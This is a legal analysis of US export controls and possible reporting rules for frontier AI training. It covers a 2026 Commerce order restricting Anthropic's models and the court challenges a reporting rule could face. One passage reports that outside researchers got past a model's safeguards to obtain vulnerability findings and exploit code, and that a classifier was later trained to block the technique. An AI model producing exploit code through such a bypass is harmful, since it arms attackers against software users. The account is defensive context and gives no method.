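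The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) on the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement explains how these controls apply to training AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Companies may need a license to export advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them for such training, or to transfer chips already abroad for that purpose. An American who supports the training in any way may also need a license.

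The provision on support partly fills a gap in the rules on cloud computing. Renting servers in Virginia to a Chinese company may not be an export, but it is certainly a service. The same is true of an American engineer's work at a laboratory in Beijing.

But BIS left the test unclear. The statement says a company needs a license only if it knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, yet it describes the activities it covers only by where the customer is headquartered. A cloud provider training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer could reasonably conclude that it needed no license. BIS does warn companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding information about what a customer is doing.

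The rule is a poor source of reports. BIS reviews applications to support military intelligence with a presumption of denial, so a provider that learns of such a use will normally turn the customer away instead of applying, and a provider that does not know of the use has nothing to report.

### The letter of June 12

BIS can also impose a license requirement on one company by sending it an *is-informed letter*. ECRA expressly allows individual notices, which take effect without public comment. Commerce has regularly sent these letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

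Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the White House. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with the company told Fortune that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

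The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination or any foreign person. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement covered releasing the models to foreign persons inside the United States and would last until BIS sent another letter.

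Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- **Emerging technology.** Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), Commerce can impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence.** Under section 744.22(b) of the EAR, BIS can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this could happen in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

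Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the company objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

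### Partial release and withdrawal

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks", and Lutnick was satisfied that there were appropriate safeguards for certain trusted partners. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, and to both their foreign employees and its own. The letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5.

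That left the more heavily safeguarded model under the stricter control. This makes some sense, because BIS could vet the organizations on a short list but not the general public.

In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also reports that Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the letter removed a capability that foreign users could still get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion.

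On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), his letter gave as reasons Anthropic's agreement to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

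So the government obtained promises to report without issuing a reporting rule. The promises concern security risks and misuse, and the published accounts describe no commitment by Anthropic to report a training run before it starts.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

BIS can control an export only if there is both an item and an export of it. Rozenshtein says the government might have been controlling the model's weights, its dangerous answers, or any use of the running model.

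Export-control law applies most easily to model weights, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that it might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

There is some basis for treating the answers as exports. ECRA's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use other items, so working attack code could qualify, and the user does receive it. But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than particular kinds of answer, and it did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop or use. Most of Fable 5's output was also unrelated to hacking.

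The main obstacle to treating remote use of a model as an export is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) own record. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. BIS presented its May 2025 statement on AI training as an update to earlier advisory opinions, but it did not say there that remote use is itself an export.

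The Harvard Law Review draws a similar conclusion from the rules on deemed exports. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code.

The government's best reply is that selling a model's answers is much like handing over the model if enough answers can reproduce it. In a process called distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of copying Claude's abilities this way. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from "object code", the version of a program that a computer runs, but the EAR does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

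The comparison is a good one. Distillation also requires far more questions than a typical customer asks, so preventing it might justify limits on heavy users but hardly explains a ban on every foreign user.

Congress seems to have assumed that BIS lacked power over remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as evidence against the government, but it is fairly weak evidence, since one chamber's view of a law does not settle what the law means, and Congress sometimes passes bills to confirm a power that an agency already has.

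### Problems with the two legal grounds

Even if remote use were an export, both grounds in the June 12 letter would have been open to attack.

The statute's wording poses a problem for the emerging-technology ground. Commerce may impose interim controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires an interagency process with a period for public notice and comment. In a June 18 letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed this process before identifying the models as an emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. The government could point out that BIS listed AI among possible emerging technologies when it asked for public comments in November 2018, but a court might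 find that too general to cover two models released nearly eight years later.

The military-intelligence ground did not require a public process, and Mayer Brown thinks there was some factual basis for it, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But section 744.22 is about users in particular countries, and Lutnick's letter also covered a Canadian accountant and a British researcher on Anthropic's staff. The government would have had to argue that, because Anthropic could not tell its users apart, no narrower control could keep the models from Chinese military intelligence.

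IEEPA's exception for informational materials further limits both grounds. Harvard Law Review says the EAR lacks this exception, but ECRA incorporates it in section 4813(b), and again for emerging technologies in section 4817. A company challenging a similar order could therefore argue that a chatbot's answers are also protected information under export-control law.

### The lawsuit and the hearing

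Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It argued that the directive went beyond ECRA and IEEPA and that it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion has employees in Canada, so even an order limited to foreigners would have affected it. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the directive and signaled that it would also seek an injunction.

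A week later the order was no longer in effect, and Legion dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had always been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore settled none of the questions it raised, and the next company to receive such a letter can make the same arguments.

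Kessler defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. Kessler said it had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters do not require the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications do. That may be correct for a letter based on section 744.22. But the testimony is a problem for the emerging-technology ground, because ECRA requires an interagency process to identify the technology. To rely on that ground, Commerce would have to show that an earlier process had already identified the technology.

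Kessler also said that BIS had relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's model-testing office, to assess the risks. When a member asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler pointed to the "tools at our disposal" for restricting models and said that developers were now aware of them. Kessler wanted developers to follow the voluntary pathway in Trump's executive order of June 2. S&P Global (2026) reported these exchanges. When asked whether the administration would publish industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

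Kessler's remark about tools amounts to a threat, and it would probably persuade most developers to share information, since few could withstand losing their foreign customers for even a few weeks. But it sets no deadline or list of questions, as a reporting duty would, and its force depends on a reading of "export" that the government has never had to defend in court.

### Training that stays in the United States

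An American laboratory exports nothing if it trains a model in its own data center, employs only citizens and permanent residents, and keeps the model for its own use. It also makes no in-country transfer, because that term refers to transfers within a foreign country, and it does not help a foreign military or intelligence service. BIS therefore has no license to grant or refuse, and cannot demand a report as a license condition.

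The government's remaining argument would rest on ECRA's power to obtain necessary information. Commerce has to take part in identifying emerging technologies, and it cannot easily decide which AI models to control without knowing which ones companies are training. This argument has some merit and might support a single questionnaire asking developers what they are building and how they protect the weights, much like a BIS survey under section 705.

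It would be a weak basis for quarterly reports. Congress listed sources that should inform the process, including public information, intelligence, reviews of foreign investments and the views of advisory committees. The list is not exclusive, but it does not include compulsory reports from private companies. BIS would also have to explain why it "necessarily" needed reports of every large training run from companies that export nothing, when the Act's powers concern exports. Chips and weights in the United States may be subject to the EAR, but under BIS's own regulations this alone does not trigger any requirement.

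Most real laboratories are easier to reach than this one because they employ foreign nationals. If BIS issued a new rule controlling the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with the source code and technology for developing them, and applied it to deemed exports, a laboratory would need a license before a researcher on a work visa could handle any of these. BIS could exempt laboratories that reported each large run before it began, including the planned training compute, the security around the run and who would have access to the weights. The report could come before training because the rule would cover the technology for developing a model as well as the finished weights.

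Questions about security and access would fit ECRA well because they concern whether foreigners might obtain the technology. Questions about training compute would also fit, because compute would determine whether the control applied. Requests for test results on biological weapons or hacking would be somewhat harder to justify, but BIS could say that it needed the results to decide how strictly to control each model. A question about whether a model deceives its developers would be difficult to connect to exports.

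A laboratory could escape such a rule by taking foreign researchers off its most advanced work, which would reduce the number of reports and drive away people the United States wants to keep. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could do much the same damage. BIS would also be regulating hiring to learn about training, and a court could well notice the mismatch, especially if BIS granted the exemption to everyone who filed the form and never refused a license.

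## How a court would review a reporting rule

Suppose Congress renews the Defense Production Act and BIS adopts its 2024 proposal as a final rule in January 2027. The first quarterly notices of planned training runs are due on April 15. A California developer plans a summer training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the reporting threshold. It doesn't want to report the run, so it sues the Commerce Department in February.

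### Getting into court

The developer first has to show *standing*, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A company that has to obey the rule can show this easily, because it will spend staff time on the reports and faces punishment if it doesn't file them. A startup whose largest model took 10^24 operations to train would probably lack standing until it had a real plan to cross the threshold. A trade association could sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them had standing.

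Nobody could have sued over the 2024 proposal, because courts review only final agency action. Once a reporting rule is final, a developer can sue before the government enforces it. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labeling rule before enforcement because they otherwise had to choose between costly compliance and the risk of prosecution. A developer subject to a reporting rule faces the same choice. But courts usually refuse to hear early challenges to a subpoena that only a court can enforce, since the company can object when the government asks a judge to enforce it.

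The general deadline for suing the government is six years. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), that period starts when a rule first injures the plaintiff, so a laboratory founded in 2035 could still challenge the 2027 rule.

### What each statute exempts from review

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) requires agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments, and it lets people whom an agency has harmed challenge the agency in court. A judge can set aside a rule that exceeds the agency's statutory power, violates the Constitution or is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means badly reasoned. Congress has exempted the three main statutes from different parts of the APA.

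Section 709 of the DPA exempts regulations from the APA's procedural requirements but substitutes similar ones. BIS must publish a rule and take comments for at least 30 days, the period it allowed in 2024. It can waive this for a temporary rule in urgent circumstances. Section 709 doesn't affect the APA's provisions on judicial review, so the developer can use them.

The government might still argue that section 705 leaves the matter to the President's discretion. The APA does not cover the President, and it bars review of decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. Commerce would say that it is exercising the President's discretion on his behalf. Lower courts have disagreed about similar arguments in cases over permits for cross-border bridges and pipelines. A judge who accepted the argument for details such as filing dates would probably still decide whether the reports help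 administer the Act, because Congress wrote that limit into section 705.

Rules issued under IEEPA are not generally exempt from the APA. Agencies can usually issue them without notice and comment, because the APA excuses rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function" from that requirement, but courts can still review the rules. Judge Nichols reviewed the TikTok restrictions under the APA.

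Under ECRA, Congress exempted Commerce from APA review and, except when it identifies emerging technologies, from notice and comment. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers (*ultra vires*). But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confined the *ultra vires* argument to extreme cases, such as an agency defying a specific prohibition in a statute, and compared it to a Hail Mary pass. So although ECRA fits domestic training worst of the statutes, a developer would find it hardest to challenge a reporting rule on that ground if Commerce issued it under ECRA. A company prosecuted for refusing to report could probably argue in its defense that the rule exceeds the statute, but few companies would want to test the law that way.

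### Finding the best reading

Before 2024, BIS would have had an advantage in a dispute over what section 705 means. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. Section 705 mentions "reports" without specifying whether they can recur indefinitely, so BIS could have argued that the section was ambiguous and asked the court to defer to its reading.

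The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether herring boats had to pay for government-required observers. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the APA requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. They must find the statute's best reading, and any other reading "is not permissible."

The decision helps BIS in one respect. Roberts accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that it gives an agency discretion, for example through a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. One of the Court's examples of an express delegation is a reporting law that requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and lets the commission define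 that term.

Because section 705 contains the word "appropriate", a court would review some of the developer's objections more strictly than others. The judge would decide without deference whether a report helps to enforce or administer the Act, because that question sets the limit of BIS's authority. Within that limit, BIS could set the threshold at 10^26 or 10^27 operations as long as it explained the choice sensibly. The dispute about repeated reports could be treated either way. A judge who saw it as a question of timing would give BIS some discretion, but one who thought a permanent duty was different in kind from a survey would not. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists how closely courts should police delegated discretion among the questions unresolved after *Loper Bright*.

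BIS's view can still persuade a judge, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it has been. Consistency is a problem because BIS called its surveys "one-time exercises" in 2015. Its factual findings are safer. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) notes that courts must still defer to agency fact-finding. A judge would be reluctant to second-guess BIS on how much military manufacturers depend on AI.

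The other statutes give the government less discretion. ECRA covers information "necessary to carry out" the Act but omits the word "appropriate". Such a word matters less under IEEPA because Congress expressly authorized reports on foreign transactions.

### Is collecting information a major question?

The developer would next invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency may need more than a plausible reading of broad statutory words to justify a rule. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades the agency had chosen systems that made individual plants run more cleanly. In 2015 it instead based its limits for existing power plants largely on shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that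 the agency needed clear authorization from Congress to restructure the country's electricity supply. The Court stressed that the claimed power was large and new, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

Mehra thinks Biden's reporting requirements could meet this standard. Developers might need new compliance systems and specialized staff, and the paperwork could delay products, though Mehra concedes that dollar figures are not readily available. As evidence of political significance, Mehra cites the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024. The developer could add that BIS had never used section 705 to supervise an industry continuously, and that Congress has debated AI for years without creating a reporting duty. The developer would also argue that reports are a first step toward control. An agency that knows about every large training run can much more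 easily pressure the companies conducting them, and Commerce showed in June 2026 that it is willing to do so.

The government has good answers to a challenge under the major questions doctrine. BIS estimated that reporting would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $2.5 million even at $500 an hour, while the power-plant rule would have cost billions. The Supreme Court's main cases under the doctrine, on evictions, vaccination, power generation, student debt and tariffs, have involved what people could do or what they owed, not what they had to report. A reporting rule also leaves the big decision to Congress and may help Congress make it, whereas the doctrine is supposed to stop the executive branch from taking such decisions away from Congress.

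A disclosure rule can still be challenged as a major question. States and business groups made that argument against the Securities and Exchange Commission's March 2024 rule requiring public companies to report on climate risks. The commission stopped defending the rule a year later, before the appeals court had ruled. That rule applied to thousands of companies and cost far more than BIS's would, so the comparison is fairly distant. On balance, the government should win this point if BIS's rule only collects information. If developers had to wait for BIS's response before starting a run, the report would in effect be a license, and the analysis would be very different.

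Commerce might also ask for a national security exception to the major questions doctrine. Mehra notes that statutes drawing on the President's foreign-affairs powers are less vulnerable to the doctrine, and that the Supreme Court upheld Trump's travel restrictions in 2018 without raising it. But three justices applied the doctrine to IEEPA in the tariff case, and an American company's training run in an American data center has little direct connection to foreign affairs.

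### Could Congress delegate this power at all?

Under the nondelegation doctrine, a court assumes that Congress did hand over the power and decides whether the Constitution allowed it. The delegation is constitutional if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who uses the power. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935.

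The Supreme Court again rejected a nondelegation challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), by six votes to three. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect money from telephone companies to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, without setting a maximum. The challengers called this an unlimited power to tax. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority, and found that it had.

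Section 705 should pass the same test, because reports must help administer an Act whose purpose is national defense, a term Congress defined. The developer's best argument is that "appropriate, in his discretion" removes any real limit. That argument is in tension with the developer's main claim that section 705 has a limit and BIS has exceeded it. A judge who worried about delegation would probably read section 705 narrowly instead of striking it down.

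ECRA and IEEPA are safer still because courts have long tolerated broad delegations in foreign affairs. Justice Gorsuch dissented in *Consumers' Research*, but in an earlier dissent, which Mehra quotes, he wrote that wide discretion may pose no problem when it concerns matters already within executive power.

### The Fourth Amendment and business records

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a compulsory demand for a company's information can count as a search. The test for whether such a demand is reasonable is lenient. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop certain practices and then demanded reports on their compliance. The Supreme Court upheld the demand because the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the demand was not too indefinite, and the information was reasonably relevant. The commission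 did not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

The first of these conditions, that the agency has statutory authority to ask, depends on section 705. If BIS has that authority, most of its questions will meet the other conditions. The developer could argue that the demand is indefinite because the 2024 draft never defined "plans", but BIS could fix that by adding a one-sentence definition. The developer could also argue that a question about whether a model can copy itself is not relevant to defense supply.

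Two later cases give the developer stronger arguments. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand, because a hotel that refused could be punished before any neutral official had reviewed the request. BIS's subpoena procedure includes such a review. But section 705 also makes it a crime to willfully violate a regulation, even if no subpoena has been issued. BIS would be wise to let a company object and get a ruling before any penalty applies.

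In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city ordinance that required Airbnb and other home-rental platforms to give the city data on their hosts every month. The judge thought the ordinance probably violated the Fourth Amendment, largely because the city demanded so much information about so many people without tying it to suspected violations.

This precedent is a greater threat to rules that make cloud providers report on customers than to rules that make developers report on themselves. A high reporting threshold would help either kind of rule survive review. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory bank reports on large cash transactions in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), though two of the justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules could raise serious constitutional problems. Very few customers rent enough computing power for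 a run of 10^26 operations, so a rule limited to them would look much less like the New York ordinance than one covering everyone who rented a single AI chip.

### The First Amendment and compelled reports

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts use for compelled disclosures:

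- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely wins.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from the *Central Hudson* case, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review** applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Most laws survive it.

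The first big court test for AI involves AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. xAI sued, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which reprints much of the decision, Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. He also rejected, for now, xAI's claim that the law was too vague, noting that the company's own complaint used the word "dataset", which it had called unclear, without difficulty. The case is on appeal, and California argues that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to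 MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

Bernal's reasoning is hard to apply to a confidential report. A notice that only BIS reads doesn't inform customers, so it is less obviously commercial speech than a summary on a website. If all compelled noncommercial speech gets strict scrutiny, the government would find it harder to justify a private report to one agency than a public announcement. That would be a strange result, and it would endanger many ordinary requirements to report to the government.

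The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and nearby states, discussed this problem in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug companies to report certain price increases and the factors behind them. The majority listed similar duties, such as reporting injuries from medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration. It saw "several compelling reasons" to presume strict scrutiny only when the government makes someone express a political or ideological message. The Eighth and D.C. Circuits had already taken that approach, the Eighth in a case about a tax form on large cash payments. The majority then upheld Oregon's requirement as a regulation of commercial speech. The partly dissenting judge would have struck down some of the questions but accepted others, including those about sales revenue and prices, which are figures similar to training compute.

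The Supreme Court may reconsider how courts review reporting rules. The first question in the drug companies' petition is whether intermediate scrutiny is the right standard for government reporting requirements (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). On June 22, 2026, the Court asked for the federal government's views, which it does in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, 2026). A ruling for the drug companies could help AI developers much more than anything in the xAI case.

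The developer would rely on two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024, which Sokhansanj and Arnold describe. One blocked a requirement that social media companies report on how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation. The other blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products pose to children, even though the assessments were confidential and meant for the state attorney general. The court applied strict scrutiny because companies had to give opinions on contested subjects.

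A November 2026 ruling on California's climate laws makes the same distinction more clearly. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It held that requiring them to disclose emissions by suppliers and other third parties, or their own predictions about climate risk, probably violated the First Amendment.

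Most of BIS's quarterly questions would be safe under that distinction because they cover facts about the company, such as the size of a cluster, the owner of the model weights and the results of completed tests. A plan for a future training run is also a fact, and reporting it doesn't require the company to take a position on a public controversy. It would be much riskier for BIS to ask a developer to estimate the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. Cloud providers could cite the ruling on third-party emissions, but a provider usually knows who is renting its chips, while a manufacturer often has to guess at its suppliers' emissions.

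The government might also argue that its rule regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. This argument succeeded for Seattle in the Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), where the city had restricted the deactivation of gig workers' accounts and also compelled written communications. The argument fits BIS's quarterly rule poorly, because that rule regulates only the report. It fits a report attached to an export license better, because the license already controls conduct.

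### What the developer can win

The developer needs relief before April 15, so it would ask for a preliminary injunction or a temporary stay of the rule. It would have to show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. Having to reveal secret plans is good evidence of such harm. But even after a company has filed, a court can order the government to return or destroy what it received, as the Supreme Court recognized in *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992).

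If the developer wins under the APA, the usual remedy is *vacatur*, which cancels the rule for everyone. A court can also send the rule back to BIS for a better explanation and leave it in force meanwhile. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions protecting people who are not parties to a case, but it did not rule on vacatur under the APA. This matters most for ECRA because, without APA review, a developer that defeated an export-control reporting rule might free only itself, and its competitors would have to keep filing or bring their own suits.

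A court could also strike out some questions and keep the others, but government lawyers have to ask for this in time. The trial judge in the Oregon case invalidated the whole reporting requirement after hearing arguments about one part of it, because the state had failed to argue early enough that the rest could stand alone. BIS should put the notice of a training run and the questions about its risks in separate provisions, and state in the rule that each can remain in effect without the other.

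### The strongest objection to each statute

| Legal basis and target | Strongest objection | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| DPA section 705: quarterly reports from developers | BIS lacks statutory authority | After *Loper Bright*, a judge decides independently whether standing reports help administer the Act |
| DPA section 705: a one-time survey | First Amendment, for questions that ask for opinions | BIS's authority for surveys is well established, so the wording of individual questions matters more |
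| IEEPA: cloud providers' reports on foreign customers | Fourth Amendment, if the rule covers too many customers | Congress expressly authorized reports on foreign transactions, and a high compute threshold answers most of the objection |
| IEEPA: an American laboratory on its own machines | No foreign interest in the training run | The statute doesn't reach the activity, and the major questions doctrine makes a stretched reading riskier |
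| ECRA: reports as a condition of an export license | First Amendment | Constitutional claims survive the exemption from APA review, but factual questions tied to a license should pass |
| ECRA: a laboratory that exports nothing | Commerce acted outside its powers | The objection is strong on the merits, but the limits on *ultra vires* claims make it hard to win |

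## Keeping submitted information confidential

Suppose the California developer fails to block the rule and sends BIS its notice on April 15, 2027. By summer BIS also has the developer's answers about where its cluster is, how it guards its model weights and what its red-team tests found. A rival would want to see the training plans, a journalist would want the test results, and a foreign intelligence service would want the security arrangements. Several laws limit who can get this information, but some apply only if the developer asks for protection, and others don't cover compelled reports.

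### The secrecy clause in the Defense Production Act

Section 705(d), as printed in the U.S. Code, makes it illegal to publish or disclose information obtained under section 705 if the President deems it confidential or the company requests confidential treatment. The Bureau of Industry and Security automatically deems every survey response confidential. A quarterly notice might not count as a survey response, because the developer sends it without receiving a survey. The developer can avoid that argument by requesting confidentiality in the notice.

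The Under Secretary who runs BIS can lift the protection by determining that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Such a determination could justify warning power companies that a new model can break into their control systems. Section 705(d) does not require BIS to tell the developer first. Anyone who willfully discloses protected information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

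Section 705(d) also expires with most of the Act. If Congress lets the Act lapse after December 11, 2026, someone could argue that the clause no longer protects the answers to BIS's 2024 AI survey. The two-year extension in section 705 covers the power to obtain information but does not mention confidentiality. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), a federal appeals court faced a similar problem with export-license applications, which Commerce had collected under a law that Congress repeatedly enacted for limited periods. The court, in an opinion by Judge Rogers, let Commerce keep withholding the applications. But Presidents had used IEEPA to keep the export rules in force during lapses, and no such substitute exists for the DPA.

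### Requests from journalists and rivals

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request federal records without giving a reason, including competitors of the company that submitted them. The agency must release the records unless it can show that one of nine exemptions applies.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion to release the information, set particular criteria for withholding it, or identify particular types of material to be withheld. No court appears to have accepted section 705(d) under this test. The section is missing from the Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (July 2026), which lists statutes that courts have approved. Commerce did rely on it four times in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments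 and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*.

A journalist could argue that section 705(d) sets no real criteria, since it protects whatever a company asks BIS to protect. BIS could reply that the clause covers a particular type of material, namely information collected under section 705. BIS should probably win, because courts have accepted export-control secrecy clauses with an equally loose exception for the "national interest".

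If Congress rewrote section 705(d), the new version might not qualify for FOIA's Exemption 3 unless it specifically cited the exemption. Under Justice Department guidance, secrecy statutes enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must include this citation to qualify. The current section doesn't need it because it dates from 1950.

A report under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is better protected from disclosure. The act's confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code section titled *Enforcement*, expressly covers information from a "reporting requirement" and cites Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. The company doesn't have to request protection, although the Secretary of Commerce can release the information in the national interest. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has no comparable clause, so a cloud provider reporting on its foreign customers would rely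 more heavily on the other protections.

BIS still has to justify its use of ECRA's clause. The law firm Husch Blackwell, representing the Chinese chipmaker YMTC, sued for documents about Commerce's decision to restrict exports to the company. In October 2025, WorldECR (2025) reported that Judge John Bates had refused to rule for BIS because the agency had not adequately explained why the records were protected. BIS won in April 2026 after further briefing, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). Bates also thought that an agency with a valid Exemption 3 claim doesn't have to separate and release the harmless parts of a record.

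### Is training compute "commercial" information?

If Exemption 3 did not apply, BIS would turn to Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" obtained from a person. For decades, courts generally treated compelled business information as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information.

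The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary, but Section 705(d) and BIS's regulation would give the developer one.

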